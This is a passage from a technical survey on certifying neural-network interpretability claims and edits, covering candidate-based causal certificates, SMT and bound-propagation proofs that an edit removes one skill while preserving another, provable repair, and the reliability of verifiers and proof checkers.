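Some certificates need very few experiments because they assume that the true explanation is on a list of candidates. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach on networks that take three handwritten digits in red or green ink as input. One digit, the pointer, determines whether the network should use the left or the right digit, and the network reports whether that digit is 5 or more. In the images the auditor observes, digits of 5 or more are always red and smaller ones always green, so the auditor cannot tell from these images whether a network uses shape or colour. For each of the three digits, it might use the shape, use the colour, require both or accept either, which gives $4^3 = 64$ candidate explanations.

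The auditor chooses an intervention for which the remaining candidates predict different results, such as recolouring a digit, runs it, and discards the candidates that were wrong. The auditor stops when the remaining candidates make the same prediction for every allowed intervention up to a chosen size. If the true explanation was on the list, it is still among them, so every prediction they share is correct. Six or fewer image edits were enough to predict the results of all 21 possible edits that make one or two changes.

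All 53,496 runs in which the true explanation was on the list ended with a correct certificate. Khanzadeh and colleagues confirmed this by carrying out all the allowed interventions.

They also built ten networks that violated the premise. In these, an internal unit encoded the size of the pointer digit, but the output did not depend on this unit and received the pointer through a separate path. All 64 candidates predicted that flipping the unit would make the network use the other digit, but flipping it changed nothing. Because the candidates all made the same prediction, the procedure gave no reason to test it. In one run the auditor flipped the unit only to find out about the left digit, saw no change in the answer and drew a false conclusion about that digit.

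When the allowed interventions included overwriting internal units, every run still ended with a certificate. With one change allowed, 51% of the certificates were void, meaning that the survivors made a wrong prediction about at least one allowed intervention, and with two or three changes allowed, all were void. For the same ten networks, every certificate that covered only image edits was correct. The list was good enough to predict the networks' behaviour but not to describe how they worked inside.

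### Checking the premise

Experiments can refute the premise but usually can't confirm it. Khanzadeh and colleagues tried up to 20 more random interventions after each run, which exposed 93% of the void certificates for two changes. These checks worked well because the survivors were wrong about many interventions. If they had been wrong about only 1% of them, 20 random checks would have missed the errors 82% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding one would have required about 300 checks.

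In this small task, an auditor could remove all doubt by running all 102 interventions that make one or two changes. The certificate would then be unnecessary, since its purpose was to replace those 102 experiments with about six.

Nobody can run every intervention on a large language model, and a list of simple explanations is unlikely to include an exactly correct one. The auditor can still test the surviving explanation on random interventions and use a confidence sequence to certify, for example, that it correctly predicts the results of at least 99% of such interventions. But the remaining 1% may include the intervention that matters most to the user.

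This statistical claim also rests on the premise that inputs are drawn in the stated way. The prompts in He and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments came from 12 templates and 149 names. An outsider can rerun the sampling code to check how the tester chose the prompts, but can't check that future users will write similar ones. Removing that premise would require a proof that covers every input in a region.

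## Proving an edit for every input in a region

In *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha prove that, for every input in a continuous region, an edit removes one skill from a small network and preserves another. They also prove that no deterministic procedure could have established the removal just by running the edited network on finitely many inputs.

### From a skill to a claim

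Their simplest network takes two numbers between 0 and 1 as input. Output A should be positive when the first number is above 0.5, and output B should be positive when the second number is above 0.5. The edit switches off the hidden neurons used for skill A.

Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the outputs of the edited network. Removal over a box $R$, in which the original network always showed the skill, means that

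$$g_A(x) \le 0 \quad \text{for every } x \in R.$$

Preservation consists of two such claims: $g_B$ stays positive throughout a box where it should be positive, and it stays at or below zero throughout a box where it should not be.

To prove removal, Uddin and colleagues use the solver z3 to check whether $R$ contains an input with $g_A(x) > 0$. If z3 finds one, anyone can run the network on it and see that the skill remains. If z3 proves that none exists, removal holds everywhere in $R$.

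The method relies on the network being made of straight pieces. Its hidden units are ReLUs, which compute $\rho(z) = \max(0, z)$, so each is either off (zero) or on (passing its input through). Take a network with one input between 0.6 and 1 and the output

$$g(x) = 0.5 - x + 2\rho(x - 0.8).$$

If $x \le 0.8$, the ReLU is off and $g(x) = 0.5 - x$, which is positive only for $x < 0.5$, outside the box. If $x > 0.8$, the ReLU is on and $g(x) = x - 1.1$, which is positive only for $x > 1.1$, also outside the box. Neither case contains a counterexample, so removal holds. With 50 ReLUs there are up to $2^{50}$ cases, about $10^{15}$. A solver can often discard many cases at once, but in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

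After a successful proof, Uddin and colleagues enlarge the box by $\varepsilon$ on every side and try again. The certified radius is the largest $\varepsilon$ for which the claim still holds. In the two-input network, the radius depends partly on where they drew the box. One box for skill B starts at 0.6, and the rule changes at 0.5, so a network that follows the rule cannot have a radius much above 0.1. In one version of the network, the radius after ablation was 0.0961.

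### A tent between the test points

Suppose a tester tries values of the first input from 0.6 to 1 in steps of 0.002. Three ReLUs are enough to hide the skill between two neighbouring test points, such as 0.700 and 0.702:

$$t(x) = 1000\,\big[\rho(x - 0.7004) - 2\rho(x - 0.701) + \rho(x - 0.7016)\big].$$

The first ReLU makes the function rise, the second makes it fall equally fast, and the third stops the fall at zero. The result is a narrow tent. If the edit removes the main pathway for skill A and leaves $g_A(x) = t(x) - 0.3$, the outputs are:

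| First input | Tent | Output A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7000 (tested) | 0 | −0.3 |
| 0.7007 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.7010 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.7013 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.7020 (tested) | 0 | −0.3 |

The skill is absent at every test point, but it survives in a band 0.0006 wide. The general proof works the same way. Any finite set of test points leaves a gap, and a tent can be made narrow enough to fit into it. The main pathway in the original network can be strong enough to outweigh the −0.3, so the network had the skill before the edit. Skill B depends only on the second input, so a solver will correctly confirm that the edit preserved it.

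Choosing each test after seeing the earlier answers doesn't help. If such a procedure approves the edit on a network that has lost the skill, we can add a tent to that network that is zero at every input the procedure tested and tall enough to make output A positive somewhere else. On the changed network, the procedure gets the same answers, tests the same inputs and approves the edit again, this time wrongly. The argument assumes that the procedure is deterministic and uses only the network's outputs, whereas a solver that uses the weights can find the tent.

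Uddin and colleagues built such an edit. It passed tests at 40,401 grid points and on 300 random inputs, and the solver proved that skill B was intact. The solver then found an input on which skill A still worked.

### What random tests add

The theorem doesn't cover testers who choose inputs at random, because nobody can know in advance where to place the tent so that they will miss it. Random testing can easily catch the constructed edit. The grid is 0.4 wide, so the surviving band takes up 0.0006/0.4 = 0.15% of it. A sample of 300 random inputs would hit the band 36% of the time, and a sample of 2,000 would hit it 95% of the time.

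Random tests can limit the size of a surviving region but can't show that there is none. If a share $p$ of the region survives, $n$ random inputs all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With no hits in 2 million samples, a tester can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1.5 millionths of the region survives.

This calculation applies to networks that nobody has tampered with. Uddin and colleagues trained 80 networks for each input size from two to five and searched for edits that passed every test but failed the proof. They found three, all among the 160 networks with four or five inputs. Each had passed the tests on a full grid and on 1,000 random inputs, as well as the preservation checks. The solver found a surviving input for each edit, but none appeared in 2 million random samples.

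Whether such a small region matters depends on who chooses the inputs. It might never come up in ordinary use, but an attacker who has the weights can find it by running the same solver. A region with little volume may also contain a large share of real inputs, since those may cluster anywhere.

The theorem also requires a continuous region. If there are finitely many inputs, testing them all is a proof, apart from rounding. One of the networks in the study adds numbers in modular arithmetic and has only 625 possible inputs. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies a circuit that closes quotation marks over a declared set of 1,280 prompts. The model is the size of GPT-2, but before verification its normalization was removed and some of its attention heads were replaced with programs. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, however, allows about $10^{47}$ prompts of ten tokens. Testing only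 some of them leaves the same difficulty as with the tent, because a network can behave differently on a single untested prompt.

*Training Under Challenge* (Yeganegi, Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) makes the same distinction for claims that training has found the best possible network. Passing a finite set of challenges isn't enough to establish such a claim without a separate argument that the challenges cover all the alternatives.

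### How far exact proofs reach

For language, the study uses tiny transformers. One of their tasks is to detect whether the input contains more opening than closing quotation marks. These transformers use simple threshold gates instead of softmax, the usual attention mechanism, because softmax involves exponentials, which z3's linear arithmetic can't express.

The proof has to cover every token sequence of a given length, plus a little noise in the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens. Checking each sequence separately took too long at every size, so Uddin and colleagues let each token be any weighted blend of the vocabulary. The blends include all the real tokens, so a proof for the blends also covers every real sequence. But the claim may fail for a blend that no user could type, and then the attempt proves nothing.

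They timed proofs that the unedited network has the skill, with a limit of 300 seconds per query:

| Numbers per token | Heads | Sequence length | No noise | Noise up to 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 4 | 32 s | 155 s |
| 8 | 1 | 6 | 40 s | 230 s |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| 12 | 1 | 6 | 31 s | timeout |
| 16 | 1 | 6 | 120 s | timeout |
| 16 | 2 | 8 | timeout | timeout |

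GPT-2 small, by comparison, uses 768 numbers per token and has 144 heads.

The largest transformer with an exactly proven edit has eight numbers per token, two heads and sequences of six tokens. The edit switches off one attention head and three MLP neurons. The proof covers removal up to a radius of 0.0156 and preservation of skill B up to 0.0125, compared with 0.0344 for skill B before the edit. The edit preserved skill B but made it less robust, which a yes-or-no test of preservation would not have shown.

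### Bound propagation

Larger networks need an inexact method, such as bound propagation. It computes limits on each layer's outputs from limits on its inputs, through to the final output. If the upper limit for skill A is at or below zero, removal holds throughout the region. If it is above zero, removal may still hold, because the limit may be loose.

The one-input example shows how much the method depends on the kind of limit used. For $x$ between 0.6 and 1, $0.5 - x$ is at most −0.1 and $2\rho(x - 0.8)$ is at most 0.4. Adding these maxima gives an upper limit of 0.3, which proves nothing. The limit is loose because the two parts reach their maxima at opposite ends of the box.

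CROWN, the method that Uddin and colleagues use, keeps track of the dependence on $x$ by bounding each nonlinear function with straight lines. In this box, the input to the ReLU runs from −0.2 to 0.2, and the line joining the two ends of its graph lies on or above it:

$$\rho(x - 0.8) \le \tfrac12 (x - 0.6).$$

Therefore

$$g(x) \le 0.5 - x + (x - 0.6) = -0.1,$$

which proves removal without separating the two cases.

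When a limit is too loose, a verifier can split the region and bound each part. In the example, even the simple calculation succeeds after a split into [0.6, 0.8], [0.8, 0.9] and [0.9, 1], with upper limits of −0.1, −0.1 and 0. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), the verifier can process tens of thousands of parts at once on a GPU.

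Straight lines can also bound softmax and layer normalization, so Uddin and colleagues could apply CROWN to a standard transformer with two layers, four heads per layer and 64 numbers per token. The noise has 448 dimensions, about nine times as many as in the largest exact proof. They also searched for noise that breaks each claim:

| Claim after the edit | Proved up to radius | Attack succeeds at |
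|---|---|---|
| Skill A removed | 0.0091 | 0.03 |
| Skill B preserved, first claim | 0.0079 | 0.05 |
| Skill B preserved, second claim | 0.0098 | 0.1 |

Nobody knows whether removal holds between 0.0091 and 0.03. On the two-input network, CROWN's radii equalled the exact ones, but that doesn't show how tight they are on the transformer. The edit is also less targeted than the earlier one. The researchers searched for a set of heads and neurons that carried only skill A, found none, and blocked attention at particular positions instead.

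Verifiers can handle larger image classifiers, especially those trained to make proofs easier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes six such networks. One classifies 83.5% of small photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66% stay correctly classified when every pixel changes by up to 2/255. Across all six networks, 5% of proof attempts reached the 1,000-second time limit.

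### Noise is not a different prompt

Replacing a single token in the standard transformer's input moves the embedding by at least 2.94, about 324 times the certified radius of 0.0091, so the certified ball around one prompt contains no other prompt. The certificate therefore doesn't cover an attacker who types a different prompt. It also doesn't cover one who feeds in vectors directly, as Concept Inversion does with image generators, because that attacker can move the embedding farther than 0.0091. The exact proofs on the threshold-gate transformers are stronger in this respect because they cover every token sequence.

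A region can also be built from rewordings of real sentences. A benchmark in the verification competition takes questions such as whether the user is talking to a robot, generates rewordings, and draws the smallest box that contains all their embeddings. The verifier must prove that a small classifier gives the right label throughout the box. The box covers changes that users might make, but rewordings that were not generated may fall outside it. The proof covers only the classifier, which has one hidden layer of 128 units, and not the much larger network that computes the embeddings.

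### A skill below the threshold can still be readable

Removal as defined here requires only that output A never rises above zero. The output can still vary with the forbidden input, and if it does, anyone who sees its raw value may be able to recover the skill by moving the threshold.

Uddin and colleagues test whether the edited network's output depends on the forbidden part of its input. They give two copies of the network inputs that differ only in that part, and the solver looks for the largest possible difference between the two outputs, called the certified influence. If it is zero, the output is independent of the forbidden part throughout the region, a property known in computer security as non-interference.

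Ablation lowered the influence from 22 to less than 0.001 in a network that kept the two skills largely apart, but only from 63 to 10 in a network that mixed them, although the solver had proved removal in both. On the exact transformer, the influence was zero. Even zero influence concerns only output A, so a probe might still find the information in an earlier layer.

Steering brings a different surprise, because a stronger dose can undo a removal. Suppose three neurons have constant activations of 1, 2 and 3, and output A is 4 times the first, minus 4 times the second, plus 2 times the third, minus 1. The output is 1, so the skill is present. A steering dose subtracts the same amount from all three activations, none of which can go below zero:

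| Dose | Activations | Output A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0 | −1 |

A developer who confirmed removal at dose 1 and then doubled the dose to be safe would bring the skill back. In networks with one hidden layer, this can't happen if all the steered neurons push output A upwards.

Steering along the average difference between two groups of activations also damaged skill B. In the two-input network, a dose of 16 lowered the certified radius for B from 0.0996 to 0.0656. In the exact transformer, no dose both removed skill A and preserved B.

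### The skill needs a definition

Every proof above starts from a rule that a computer can evaluate, such as whether the input has more opening than closing quotation marks. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that no such rule exists for real harmful capabilities. People disagree about whether an answer helps someone build a weapon, and whether a sentence is dangerous can depend on the conversation it appears in.

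A developer could use a trained classifier to define harm and prove that the classifier's score stays below a threshold. The classifier would then become part of the trusted base, and the proof would remain valid even where the classifier is wrong. A poor definition of harm would therefore produce a precise and true certificate for the wrong property, as happened to the hospital in the earlier example.

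This also limits testing, which requires a way to decide whether the skill appeared. A tester can ask people to judge a few hundred answers, but a solver needs a formula, written in advance, that determines whether any possible answer shows the skill.

### Who checks the prover

When no surviving input exists, z3 gives the reader only "unsatisfiable". Uddin and colleagues compared their proofs with attacks and grids of test points, and this comparison could expose some errors. A reader can also rerun z3, but a bug would produce the same wrong answer again.

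In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one answer that counted as wrong. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems and had one wrong answer. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58 and Agate, an unfinished newcomer, 955. In some of these cases, the tool reported a counterexample without providing a valid one. Ladner and colleagues explain that the organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. One benchmark avoids this problem by using 100 logic puzzles with known answers.

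As with LEDA's planarity test, the verifier should output a witness. Isac, Barrett and colleagues added this to the verifier Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). The witness is a tree. Each branching splits on whether a ReLU is on or off, and each leaf has a list of numbers showing that its case is impossible.

In the one-input example, the tree has two leaves. Where the ReLU is off, a counterexample would have to satisfy $-x \le -0.6$, because it lies in the box, and $x \le 0.5$, because its output isn't negative. Adding the two inequalities gives $0 \le -0.1$, which is false. The numbers at this leaf are the weights in the sum, both 1.

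For constraints $Ax \le b$ with weights $\lambda$, the checker tests three conditions, as *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) sets out:

$$\lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda^{\top}A = 0, \qquad \lambda^{\top}b < 0.$$

If they hold, the weighted sum of the constraints implies that zero is at most a negative number, so no input satisfies them all. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable weights exist for every impossible leaf. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) adds that with $d$ variables, at most $d+1$ of the weights need to be nonzero.

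Each leaf is easy to check, but there may be a huge number of them. Isac and colleagues point out that short proofs for every true claim of this kind would imply NP = coNP. Wurm (2026) shows in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that non-interference for ReLU networks is coNP-complete, so short proofs for every true non-interference claim would also imply NP = coNP.

Producing proofs also slows verifiers down. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), the proofs take up a lot of memory, and verifiers have to switch off some optimisations. The best method in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) for removing unnecessary proof steps made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and checking 30% to 88% faster, but added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. The competition doesn't yet require proofs,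 but its organisers name this as a longer-term goal.

Marabou's first proof checker was a C++ program, which raised doubts about rounding and bugs in the checker itself. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) replaces it with one written in Imandra, a programming language and prover, and formally proves that the method is sound. *TorchLean* takes a similar approach for bound propagation. It treats outside solvers as untrusted and uses Lean to check the bounds they export.

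The most recent work, Philipp's *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), reports that z3 wrongly returned "unsatisfiable" for a simple problem about finite sets and for some integer problems under unusual settings. These bugs don't affect the proofs about edits, which use only linear arithmetic on real numbers. Philipp's AI agents extended z3 to write certificates, including Farkas weights, and built two formally verified checkers for them. The checkers and a separate chain for bit-level problems certified all 3,726 queries from a set of verified programs. They accept only the kinds of query that one program verifier produces, so they would need adapting before they could check an edit.

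The same project found errors in established checkers. One of them, drat-trim, read −010 as −8, because a leading zero can mark a number in base eight, and so accepted a proof that a solvable problem had no solution. In another case, a solver ignored some of the commands in its input and produced a valid proof for a different problem. To catch this second kind of error, a checker must read the original problem. For an edit, it must read the actual network file and the claim, not the solver's translation of them.

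### Proofs about real numbers, networks that round

A proof that is correct for exact arithmetic can still fail for the program that runs, which uses floating-point arithmetic. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched systematically for such cases and found inputs that violated a supposedly exact verifier's robustness claims. They also built networks that made a second kind of verifier give wrong results. The order of operations matters too, as *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) stresses, so a proof may hold on one machine and fail on another.

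A safety margin can keep rounding errors from invalidating a proof. Uddin and colleagues estimate that rounding changes their small networks' outputs by about $10^{-13}$, so they prove that the output stays below the threshold by at least $10^{-9}$. Without a margin, they constructed a claim that z3 proved but that the running program violated by roughly $10^{-16}$ on about a quarter of a region. They report margins for the main proofs on the two-input network and for every proof on the threshold-gate transformer, but not for the standard transformer.

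Rounding also complicates counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by up to a small tolerance, so two tools could give opposite answers and both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample refutes another tool's proof only if, when the organisers run the network with fixed software, it meets the conditions exactly.

### Computing an edit that meets the guarantee

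A developer can start from the required property and solve for weights that satisfy it, rather than make an edit and then try to prove that it worked. LEACE does this for linear erasure, and provable repair does it for a network's outputs.

Changing a weight in a ReLU network can affect both how steep the output is and where ReLUs switch on. The output therefore doesn't change linearly with the weight, and repairing even one layer is NP-hard. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) avoid this problem by running two copies of the network. The first keeps the original weights and determines which ReLUs are on. The second computes the output using the repaired weights and the first copy's switches. The output is then linear in the changes to any one layer, so standard linear programming software can find the smallest repair efficiently.

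In their example, a network outputs −0.5 for the input 0.5 and −1 for the input 1.5. The repaired outputs should lie between −1 and −0.8 and between −0.2 and 0. If $\Delta_2$, $\Delta_3$ and $\Delta_4$ are changes to weights in the first layer, the new outputs are

$$N'(0.5) = -0.5 - 0.5\Delta_2, \qquad N'(1.5) = -1 - 1.5\Delta_2 + 1.5\Delta_3 + \Delta_4.$$

The first requirement means $\Delta_2$ must be at least 0.6. With $\Delta_2 = 0.6$, the second requires $1.5\Delta_3 + \Delta_4$ to be at least 1.7. The smallest total change is $\Delta_2 = 0.6$, $\Delta_3 \approx 1.13$ and $\Delta_4 = 0$, which gives outputs of −0.8 and −0.2. If no change to a layer could meet the requirements, solving the linear program would show this, which fine-tuning can't show.

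Anyone can check a repair on a finite list of inputs by running the repaired network on them. The method is more valuable when the requirement covers infinitely many inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe a digit classifier whose accuracy falls from 96.5% to 20% on foggy images. A straight line from a clear image to its foggy version passes through every intermediate amount of fog. Along this line, a ReLU network's output consists of straight pieces, so repairing the ends of each piece is enough to repair the whole line. The method is practical for lines in large networks and for two-dimensional regions in medium-sized ones, but not for a ball in 448 dimensions.

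The repaired network also needs software that can run the two linked copies. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that keeps the ordinary architecture. *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) combines repair with bound propagation. Its bounds are formulas in the new weights, so the method can choose weights for which the whole input region provably maps into the allowed outputs. Tao and Thakur tested it on image classifiers and on BERT models that classify sentiment. A removal claim has the same form, with "output A is at most zero" defining the allowed outputs, so in principle the method could compute a certified removal directly.

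*WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repairs the layer just before a transformer's final classification layer. It uses a linear approximation of how a weight change affects the network, solves for the change, and repeats. The guarantee that other chosen examples keep their labels depends on this approximation being accurate, so the researchers check those examples on the real network afterwards. Each repaired example also gets a certified radius within which its label can't change. But the radius applies to the vector that enters the repaired layer, after nearly all of the transformer has run, and the certificate doesn't limit how far changing one word of the input can move that vector.
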